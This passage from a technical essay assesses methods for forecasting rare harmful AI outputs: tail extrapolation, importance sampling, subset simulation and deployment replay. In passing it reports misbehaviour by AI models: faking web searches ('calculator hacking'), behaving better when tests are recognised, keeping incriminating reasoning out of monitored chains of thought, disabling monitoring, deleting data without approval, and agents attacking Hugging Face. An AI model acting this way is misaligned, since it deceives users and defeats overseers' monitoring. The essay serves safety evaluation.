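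*Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes a separate check of calibration for outcomes above a high threshold. A similar check on the Gumbel-tail method could show whether it does worst on the most dangerous models, if the forecasts came with full distributions. It would need far more comparisons than Jones and colleagues had. They had at most 76 at each of the larger deployment sizes, so only about four outcomes would lie above the level that one in 20 should exceed. The check also applies only to the scale tested, so it can't show that forecasts for a billion queries are calibrated.

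### Designing a better test

One way to learn more from an intermediate test is to compare forecasts at several nested scales. A developer could use the same 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000, 100,000 and a million, and then repeat the exercise with 10,000 evaluation queries. Comparing the two series would help show whether the errors depend on the extrapolation ratio or on how far into the tail the forecast goes.

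Cost limits the largest scale that can be tested. At 100 responses per query, a million queries would require generating and grading 100 million responses. At that scale, the developer would probably have to use the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword instead, and check at the smaller scales that this leads to similar conclusions to sampling responses.

The developer should also write down the forecasts before running the larger test, along with the choice of k, the formula for survival probabilities and any rules for excluding queries. As the worked example showed, the choice of formula alone can nearly halve a billion-query forecast. If the developer picks whichever version best matches the results, they are partly fitting the forecast to the test queries.

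The developer should report whether each forecast was too high or too low and plot these errors against the extrapolation ratio. The rank term makes forecasts too high on average even when the tail is perfectly straight, so an average error of zero at every ratio would be a sign that a bend in the tail is offsetting the rank term.

If ξ were 0.1, for example, the average error would stay near zero at ratios of 10 and 100 and then become increasingly negative. At a ratio of a million, the forecast would be too low by more than 10β on average. Individual forecasts at a ratio of 100 scatter by 2β or more, so this pattern would only show in averages over many forecasts.

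Schwarzer and Niekum suggest refitting the line with different values of k, an easy extra check that helps tell noise from a bend in the tail. If the forecast moves steadily in one direction as k goes from 10 to 20 to 50, the straight line is probably wrong. A stable forecast is weaker evidence that the line is right, because a failure mode that is absent from the evaluation can't affect the forecast at any k.

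The test should also cover many behaviours, models and sources of queries. Results from models that share training data are not fully independent evidence. Using different query writers matters most for hidden modes, because one writer may often produce a kind of query that another almost never does.

Such a test is much better at exposing a bad forecast than at confirming a good one. Suppose the straight line predicted a p of 0.026 for the worst of 100,000 queries, but the test found 0.5. If the forecast were right, a p that high would occur by chance only about three times in a million. Even if the true scale parameter were 1.5 times the fitted value, it would occur only about once in 1,000 tests. The developer could then discard the billion-query forecast, because it depends on the same line. A test can also catch simple mistakes, such as using the misprinted formula in Jones and colleagues'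 paper.

If the forecasts pass, the developer has good evidence that the line is about right at the scales tested, for those behaviours, models and kinds of query. Passing also gives some support to a forecast at ten times that scale. At a million queries, the tails in the table still range from 3% to 16%, and a developer might make the same release decision at either end. At a billion, they range from 8% to 87%, and these figures don't account for any hidden mode.

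## Can a different method check the forecast before release?

The fitted line and the intermediate-scale test both depend on drawing queries at random, so the developer rarely sees the failures that matter most. With importance sampling or subset simulation, the developer deliberately produces more failures than random sampling would, then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for this. Neither method requires a fitted curve, so in principle a developer could use them to check a Gumbel-tail forecast at scales far larger than an ordinary test can cover.

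### Importance sampling

Suppose the model complies with the chlorine gas request once in every 10,000 attempts, and a developer wants to estimate this elicitation probability. The developer samples an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weights each harmful response to correct for how much more often the altered version produces it.

Let P(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y, and A(y) the probability that the altered version does. Let h(y) be 1 if the grader judges the response harmful and 0 if not. Multiplying and dividing by A(y) gives

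$$p=\sum_y P(y)\,h(y)=\sum_y A(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{A(y)}\,h(y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the altered version. The developer can therefore draw s responses from that version and compute

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{P(y_i)}{A(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

As a small example, suppose the model has only two harmful answers to the request.

| Harmful answer | Original model | Altered version | Weight |
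|---|---|---|---|
| Short version | 0.00006 | 0.3 | 0.0002 |
| Long version | 0.00004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

In 500 responses, the altered version gives about 150 short answers and 50 long ones. The estimate is (150 × 0.0002 + 50 × 0.0004)/500 = 0.0001, which is correct, with a standard error of about 6%. If the developer had drawn 500 responses from the original model, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer. It would have needed about 2.8 million responses to match the 6% error.

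Now suppose that the original model also has a harmful answer in another language. The original model gives it with probability 0.0009, and the altered version gives it once in a million responses. The true p is now 0.001. In 1,999 runs out of 2,000, the 500 responses include no such answer, so the developer still gets an estimate of about 0.0001 and a standard error of about 6%. Repeating the run will almost certainly give the same result, and the developer cannot tell from the data that the estimate is a tenth of the true value.

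In the one remaining run, a single response has a weight of 900 and pushes the estimate up to 1.8, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs equals the true value. But a developer who does one run will almost always get a figure that is far too low.

Angell and colleagues require that the altered version be able to produce every response that the original can. The example meets this condition, but the estimate still fails, because a response counts even if the altered version produces it only once in a million times.

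### How well importance sampling has worked

Wu and Hilton (2024) set up the problem that much of the later work builds on in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed a model random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbled English words, and asked how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. Because the randomness is in the inputs, the altered sampler here generates inputs that trigger the token more often. The models had only one, two or four layers, so the researchers could run about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and type of input. They tested their estimators on tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, allowing only 65,536 runs of the model for each estimate.

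Importance sampling was more accurate than two methods that fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate its tail. But its estimates were often exactly zero, because the search had found no input that triggered the token. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined at zero, so before measuring the error they adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but a developer who needs the estimate can't make the same adjustment, because they don't have the true probabilities.

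Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs with an error measure that can handle estimates of zero. They also found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. The better of the two extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. It performed best when the measure penalized underestimates heavily, while Parulekar and Liu's own method did better or about as well when the penalties were roughly even. A developer choosing an estimator for a release decision therefore has to decide first how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

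Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete responses from models of practical size. For each StrongREJECT request, they drew 1,000 responses from an altered version of the model and compared the resulting estimate with the fraction of harmful responses in 10,000 ordinary samples. Most estimates were close to that fraction. They report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and that 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested the method on two models with 20 leading questions meant to elicit flattery and 20 meant to elicit invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

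The saving of 10 to 20 times is the ratio between the two sample sizes, so it may understate the benefit for rarer failures. But the comparison is also weakest for rare failures. A query with p = 0.0001 should produce about one harmful response in 10,000, and a count of one is compatible with any p from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. Even a count of ten leaves a range of 0.00048 to 0.0018. (Angell and colleagues print the upper figure as 0.00018, which is below the estimate itself and so must be a misprint.)

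They also left out requests with no harmful response in the 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B, that was more than four-fifths of the requests. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about the cases where a developer most needs importance sampling. One published estimate for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion. At that rate, a developer would need about 200 billion ordinary samples to expect a single harmful response. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, although one paraphrase had an estimated p of 0.14. The zero could mean that the model very rarely responds harmfully to the original wording, or that the sampler missed the harmful responses.

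*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), a forum post by Pernice and Aranguri, reports a larger reduction in the number of rollouts (sampled responses) needed. They tested Qwen 3 4B on harmful requests from HarmBench, using a series of model versions that ranged from one that misbehaves often to the original. They measured how often the worse versions complied, fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extended the line to the original. This method also extrapolates, so it can't check a forecast without relying on curve-fitting.

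The figure of 30 also comes from a test of how well each method separates two groups of requests, not how accurately it estimates rates. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model never complied with in 100 attempts and divided them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. A method could separate the two groups perfectly even if every rate it estimated were ten times too high. Importance sampling did worse on this test, but Pernice and Aranguri used a single altered version as it stood, whereas Angell and colleagues searched for the version that gave the most stable estimates.

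### From one query to many

Most of these results concern p, the probability of a harmful response to one query. Better estimates of p for the 1,000 evaluation queries improve the points to which the developer fits the line, as Angell and colleagues and Parulekar and Liu both suggest. But those estimates can't show where the line goes after the last point. To check the forecast, the developer has to estimate how often rare queries occur.

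Importance sampling can also check the forecast before release. The developer draws queries from an altered source that produces dangerous ones more often, and weights each query by its probability under the ordinary source divided by its probability under the altered one. But nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a particular message. A developer could calculate it for queries written by a language model, as in Jones and colleagues' tests, but the check would then apply only to that model's queries.

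### Subset simulation

Engineers developed subset simulation to estimate how likely a structure is to fail, according to *SCARCE* (2026), a paper that adapts it to AI models. The idea is to reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Let L₁ be the elicitation score that one query in ten exceeds, L₂ the score that one in ten of those exceeds, and so on. Then

$$\Pr(\psi>L_6)=\Pr(\psi>L_1)\prod_{j=2}^{6}\Pr(\psi>L_j\mid\psi>L_{j-1})=0.1^6=10^{-6}.$$

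To find a one-in-a-million score, the developer never needs to draw a one-in-a-million query directly. The procedure works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 queries at random, score them, and set L₁ so that the top 100 exceed it.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 queries to produce 900 new ones. Reject any change that takes the score below L₁, and accept the others at rates that keep the queries representative of the top tenth of the source.
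3. Set L₂ so that the top 100 of these 1,000 queries exceed it, and repeat until L₆.

This takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 queries. A developer who drew that many at random would have a 99.5% chance of missing every query in the top millionth. Errors compound across the steps, but if the queries in each set were independent, the standard error of the final frequency would be only about 23% of the estimate. The true error is larger because queries descended from the same starting point resemble each other.

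The six levels are estimates of Q(10), Q(100) and so on up to Q(1,000,000), so the developer can plot them on the same graph as the Gumbel-tail line. In the worked example, the line gives a p of 0.066 at a million queries. A tail with a ξ of 0.1 would be about 3β above the line at that point, while a 23% error in the frequency shifts the score by only about 0.23β. The developer could therefore tell the two tails apart even if the real error were several times larger. The earlier method would need about ten independent tests of 100,000 queries each to do the same. Three more steps would reach one in a billion, bringing the total to 8,200 queries.

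The developer would also have to estimate p for each query. Using importance sampling with 500 responses per query, the 5,500 queries would require 2.75 million responses, compared with 500 million for a direct test of a million queries. The combined result would contain errors from both methods.

Subset simulation can miss failures because it searches for them through small changes to queries. Suppose the highest-scoring ordinary queries are about chemistry, and a hidden failure mode consists of requests in a language that the safety training barely covered. If none of the early queries are in that language, and partial changes towards it don't raise the score, the procedure will keep refining the chemistry questions. It will give a precise estimate for the ordinary tail but leave out the hidden mode.

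Related methods split partly written responses instead of changing queries. *SCARCE* groups these with subset simulation because both multiply conditional probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps a collection of unfinished responses, each with a weight equal to its share of the total probability. If a group with a combined weight of 0.01 receives ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001. The paper proves that neither copying the responses nor having the model continue them changes the expected estimate of the rare event's probability. As with importance sampling, the estimate from a single run can still be far off even though the average is correct.

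Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to the model's internal values instead of its text, because small changes are easier to make there. Their estimates were centred closer to the truth than those of the other methods, but were more scattered. To make the changes, they had to assume a distribution for the internal values, and some of their largest underestimates arose because this distribution didn't match the real one at the extremes. More searching didn't fix this, because the sampler still drew from the assumed distribution.

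### RareTrap and related estimators

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) may be the most extensive use of subset simulation on large models so far. The researchers tested a method called RareTrap on ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap needs only the ability to send prompts and read responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. The researchers estimated how often each model would produce a response of at least 20,000 tokens and, for the open-weight models, how often it would fall into extreme repetition.

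They report needing as few as 200 evaluations, but only when at least 10% of the prompts triggered the behaviour, so they were simply counting common events. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models. The other tests in the main experiments took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations. GPT-5.4 exceeded 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on an estimated 0.03% at its high reasoning setting.

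The results for Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 show how sharply a tail can change. In one test, 10% of prompts led to responses of more than 637 tokens and 1% to more than 1,267. Extending a line through these two points, with length on a logarithmic scale, gives a rate of about one prompt in a million for responses that reach the 20,000-token limit. The estimated rate was 0.93%, nearly 10,000 times as high, because almost every response that passed 1,267 tokens continued to the limit. An ordinary test of 1,000 prompts would have revealed this jump, since about nine responses would have reached the limit. If a similar jump began at one prompt in 100,000, the ten highest scores from 1,000 prompts would probably not reveal it. Subset simulation could still find it if there were prompts with progressively longer responses leading up to the jump.

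The prompts were short strings of mostly meaningless characters, built from the vocabulary of a small language model. Eshra and colleagues used them because they needed a source whose probabilities they could define exactly, and they warn that the results do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. Using a different small model to build the prompts sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of up to about 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of extreme repetition was 5.0% with one source of prompts and 0.09% with another.

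The procedure can also stall. In one sensitivity test on Qwen3-14B, the first two levels were both 275 tokens, and the researchers reported no probability after 5,500 evaluations. They note that tied scores can bias the estimates and that RareTrap doesn't yet correct for this. A developer who measured p by counting harmful responses would also get many ties, because most ordinary queries would have a count of zero.

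Other estimators from 2026 are less directly related to safety forecasting. Angell and colleagues describe one by Dorman and colleagues that samples rare responses directly, but Dorman and colleagues tested it on the readability of text from a model trained on short stories. Eshra and colleagues mention work by Kim and colleagues (the "Five-Nines" paper) and by Cao and colleagues on rare outcomes across many inputs.

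### How far down the estimates have been confirmed

Wu and Hilton's comparison covers probabilities as low as one in a billion, by far the lowest of these studies, but only for single tokens from tiny models. A one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the "true" probability is uncertain too.

For complete responses from larger models, the comparisons cover only much higher probabilities. With 100,000 samples per request, Pernice and Aranguri could detect rates down to about one in 100,000, but they tested only whether their method could sort the requests. Angell and colleagues used 10,000 samples, which is enough to detect rates down to about one in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings, running RareTrap five times in each. In all four, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling.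 They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons covered, and the lowest estimate in their main results is about one in 4,000.

None of these comparisons tests an estimate of how often a one-in-a-million query would occur in real traffic. A developer who used subset simulation to check a forecast at a billion queries would be relying on the method's mathematics well beyond the range anyone has tested on a comparable problem.

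### What agreement would show

Suppose subset simulation gives a one-in-a-million level of p = 0.07, close to the Gumbel-tail forecast of 0.066. How much this agreement supports the forecast depends on which assumptions the two methods share.

| Assumption | Gumbel-tail method | Importance sampling over queries | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query source matches deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
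| The grader is accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tail is straight | Yes | No | No |
| The altered source includes the important failures | No | Yes | No |
| Small changes lead to the important failures | No | No | Yes |

Agreement between the two estimates would be good evidence that the ordinary tail doesn't bend much before one in a million, which is hard to show with an intermediate-scale test. It would be much weaker evidence against a hidden failure mode, because the 1,000 evaluation queries would probably include no examples of that mode and subset simulation might never reach it from those queries. Both estimates could then be too low for the same reason.

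Agreement between the two estimates doesn't rule out errors in the assumptions they share. For example, if the query source contains too few jailbreak attempts, both estimates will be too low. Wu and Hilton suggest using a source broad enough to give some probability to any query that could appear in deployment. This would make it harder to leave out a kind of query entirely, but the developer would still have to know how common each kind is to make a forecast.

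Grading mistakes would also affect both methods. If the true rate of harm is one in a million responses and the grader wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, about 99% of the flagged responses will be harmless. Any procedure that searches for high scores will favour responses that fool the grader. The developer can reduce this problem by having people read the highest-scoring responses, but they won't see harmful responses that the grader passed as safe.

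Disagreement between the methods is often more useful than agreement. If subset simulation gives a p of 0.4 instead of 0.066, the developer can rerun the queries it found. If those queries produce harm 40% of the time, the only remaining question is whether they are as common as the method estimated. A result far below the forecast is harder to interpret, because the tail may be bounded or the search may have missed the worst queries.

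A line fitted to ten scores is noisy even when the tail is straight. If a developer has a reliable estimate from subset simulation, they should use it instead of the line at that level, whether or not the two agree.

### Deliberate search for failures

A red team can also look for failures without estimating how common they are. If it finds a query with a p of 0.9, anyone with access can confirm that the failure exists by sending the query again and reading the responses, without relying on a statistical model.

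Whether the red team's query contradicts a forecast depends on how often ordinary users send something like it. Suppose the developer forecast a worst-query risk of 0.33 for a billion queries. If users send something similar even once in ten million queries, the forecast is far too low. If the query ends in a long string of characters that nobody would type by chance, the forecast could still be right for ordinary traffic, but the model would be unsafe against an attacker who found the same string.

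Eshra and colleagues point out that red-teaming concentrates on prompts that work and so loses the connection to how often they would occur. Wu and Hilton explain that any red-teaming method can restore this connection by serving as an importance sampler, if the tester can calculate how likely each prompt was under both the search and the ordinary source of prompts. An automated search can sometimes provide these probabilities, but a person who invents a jailbreak can't calculate how likely they were to invent it.

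An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence, because its value depends on how hard the red team tried and whether it tried the right things. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A red team could similarly fail to find a language model's secret trigger phrase. Importance sampling and subset simulation would probably miss it too, because both have to find examples of a failure before they can measure its frequency.

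Search is most useful for finding failure modes that random sampling would miss. Once a red team has found one, the developer can add the kind of query that triggers it to the altered source used for importance sampling. The resulting estimate will include the failure mode if the developer can work out how often such queries occur in ordinary use.

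## What can be learned by checking forecasts after release?

A developer that has already released one model can forecast how the next will behave, using records of what people ask the current one. It can then check the forecast once the new model is out. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for the GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

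### Replaying old conversations

In a method called deployment simulation, the researchers take random conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders label each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share they flag is the forecast. A separate automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. After release, the same graders label a sample of the new model's real replies.

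The method's forecast is based on one model's users and has to hold for the next model's users. The method fits no curve and hardly extrapolates in the number of queries, because the simulation and the check both use hundreds of thousands of conversations.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They forecast rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used GPT-5 conversations only for replay. Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that calls the model directly, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

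The team filed its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the new forecasts, but the main results don't come from forecasts made before release. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were entirely retrospective.

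### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would match the previous model's.

The real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the models had no failures on the test prompts, so the comparison was a tie.

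A developer can't use the 92% figure directly, because nobody knows before release which rates will change by that much. A more useful figure is how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. The published rates show that it predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12. In one of the 10, the simulation predicted that self-harm failures would fall more than fivefold with GPT-5.2, but the real rate barely fell.

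The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates. Both forecasts had a typical error of about a factor of 1.5.

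The main statistical test for GPT-5.4 also found no overall gain over reusing the previous rates. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. That average depends heavily on a few common behaviours, and the simulation would have done better on average without the "fabricated facts" category. The simulation also did better on average than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this result as confirmatory because they had corrected errors in the data after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts filed before release did not significantly beat either the previous rates or Challenging Prompts.

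Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the previous rates in eight of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold. But this comparison is a mild case of the forecaster's dilemma, since using the previous rates means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed.

The largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when in fact the rate roughly tripled.

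The method did better at discovering calculator hacking. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have caught it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in that traffic, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would find a rare one.

### Simulated surroundings and changed traffic

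To find the cause of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4) be the real rate, and let r(5.4 → 5.2) be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the effect of using older conversations. The second is the effect of the simulated environment, for example when a web search returns different results than it would in real use. If one factor is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

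The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users. They have since fixed this difference.

A developer can measure the environment error before release by replaying the current model's conversations with the current model. The error from changed traffic can't be measured until people use the new model. This second error was modest across these releases, but the researchers warn that it may not be if a new model can do something quite different from the old one.

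The test with WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, gives some idea of how much less accurate forecasts are when they rely on old conversations. Its forecasts missed by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. Replaying WildChat still predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, so researchers without access to private conversations can make rough forecasts too.

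Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files, run programs and contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. The researchers instead used another language model to simulate the results of the agent's actions, using about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the simulator got access to the original code, the original session and other records, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

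### When the model can tell that it is being tested

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, any forecast based on that test will be too low. An intermediate-scale test won't reveal the problem if its queries look as artificial as those in the evaluation set. If the model in the worked example were ten times as likely to misbehave when the same queries came from real users, the line through the corrected points would reach a p of 0.71 at a billion queries, instead of 0.33.

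Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether sessions were evaluations. It classified 98.9% to 100% of sessions in each group of conventional tests as evaluations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the figures were 5.4% for real traffic and 5.1% for simulated traffic. Many of the conventional tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

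A model that can recognise a test may not think about being tested while it answers, so the researchers also checked its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions and reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 62% to 76%. In real traffic, those rates were 0.018% and 0.12%. In the simulation, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure.

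This is good evidence that replayed conversations look real to the model. It's weaker evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't affect the forecasts, because similar averages can hide differences in the few situations that matter. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which shares the paper's title, says tool errors are a common trigger for thoughts about being tested. Williams and colleagues write that unexpected tool failures also often lead to misbehaviour. A simulation that reproduces tool failures poorly could therefore misjudge both test awareness and misbehaviour.

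### Failures too rare to count

All these forecasts concern behaviours that are common enough to be counted. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss.

Checking a forecast after release can also miss rare failures, because the researchers grade only a sample of the real traffic. If a model answers a billion messages and the researchers grade 700,000 of them, there is a 93% chance that the sample will miss a failure that happened 100 times. Users or victims may report some of the missed failures, but their reports don't give a reliable count. A forecast of rare failures can therefore remain unvalidated even after release.

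The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would catch any with at least ten examples in the sample. A new kind that occurred once in 100,000 replies could have gone unnoticed and would still produce 10,000 failures in a billion replies.

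The researchers suggest that later versions could replay risky conversations more often and then correct for the imbalance, as in importance sampling. This would help with rare failures in conversations like those the developer already has, but not with failures that become possible only with a new ability.

### What a track record says about the next model

If the graders, the simulation and the users stay much the same, past forecast errors are a reasonable guide to errors in the next model's forecast. If the forecast is 10 violations per 100,000 replies, the real rate would then typically be between about 7 and 15, though the forecast would occasionally be off by much more. A developer could also learn which categories the simulation usually gets wrong.

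The 60 comparisons provide less evidence than 60 independent trials would, because one change to the software or the traffic can shift all 20 categories in a release. In the extreme case, there are only three independent trials, one per release. Even if all three had gone well, the 95% upper limit on the chance of a bad forecast next time would be 63%, because with a 37% chance of a good forecast each time, the chance of three in a row is about 5% (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05).

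A good forecasting record on common behaviours is also weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. GPT-5.4 produced harassment in about one reply in 1,600, so the researchers could estimate that rate by counting. To forecast a failure that happens once in a billion replies, a developer has to extrapolate the tail of a distribution, and counting harassment accurately doesn't test whether that tail is straight. A hidden failure mode may also be specific to the new model, in which case no earlier forecast could have been tested against it.

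Improving a forecasting method can also interrupt the record of how forecasts compare with outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, forecast that about 56 in every 100,000 replies would break the company's harassment policy, and it warned of sometimes significant biases in its estimates. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that OpenAI could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed the simulation too much. OpenAI promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

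The new harassment forecast, for the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000, compared with 56 in the old forecast. In the new simulation, harassment did not differ significantly between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the gap must come from the changed measurements or an error in the old forecast, rather than from an improvement in the model. A developer could avoid this confusion by running the old forecasting method alongside the new one for at least one release.

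The GPT-5.6 card includes a check of the simulation itself, in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol included a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad replies about mental health. OpenAI called a change significant if it passed a test at the 10% level, without correcting for the number of categories tested, so up to one category in ten could pass by chance.

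The card also includes one comparison with real use. A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' use of the model. This is encouraging, but some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using a nearly finished GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast didn't rely only on the old model's traffic.

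OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which the company's monitors read. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitors missed. A behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could also still occur in up to one task in 18,000.

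None of the rates that OpenAI discusses in the text of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards is close to one in a million. The published comparisons therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about forecasts of common misbehaviour, but none about whether anyone can forecast the worst query in a billion.

Some serious failures also happen outside the traffic that a simulation covers. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face. Even an accurate forecast based on ChatGPT conversations or employees' coding sessions would not have covered that situation.

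### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also shorten the extrapolation by releasing the model in stages, starting with a few users. Each stage then tests the forecast at an intermediate scale, using real queries instead of synthetic ones.

Suppose the developer expects a billion queries and has tested 1,000. The forecast has to extrapolate across six powers of ten. A rollout to a random 1% of traffic brings 10 million queries, and a new line fitted to the top ten of those only has to extrapolate across two.

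The table applies this to the worked example for bounded, straight and heavy tails. Before the rollout, the developer would forecast a worst-query risk of 33% in all three cases. The figures do not account for noise in the fitted lines.

| Tail shape ξ | Worst query in the 1% rollout (90% range) | New forecast for a billion | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 4% to 7% | 10% | 8% |
| 0 | 10% to 25% | 33% | 33% |
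| +0.1 | 27% to 74% | 78% | 87% |

At 100,000 queries, a single test could hardly distinguish these three tails. At 10 million, the ranges no longer overlap, and the new forecasts are close to the truth. A rollout of this size would also have a 63% chance of including at least one query from a hidden failure mode that accounts for one in 10 million queries.

The developer still has to find the worst query. With 10 million queries, that would require either a score that takes less compute than repeated sampling or a filter that picks out the suspicious queries first.

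The users also have to be a random sample. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5, and it restricted internal access to Astra before widening it. Steps like these can catch many problems, but few partners or employees are trying to misuse the model.

A staged rollout works well for harms that a developer can tolerate in small numbers. In the worked example, the riskiest 1% of queries would cause about 6,800 failures in a billion queries, and so about 68 in the 1% rollout. If the developer finds all 68, it can estimate the failure rate with a standard error of about 12% and decide whether to continue.

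If a single failure is unacceptable, staging does much less. Suppose that a fraction f of the planned n queries passes without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/(fn), so the expected number of failures over the whole deployment could be as high as

$$n\times\frac{3}{fn}=\frac{3}{f}.$$

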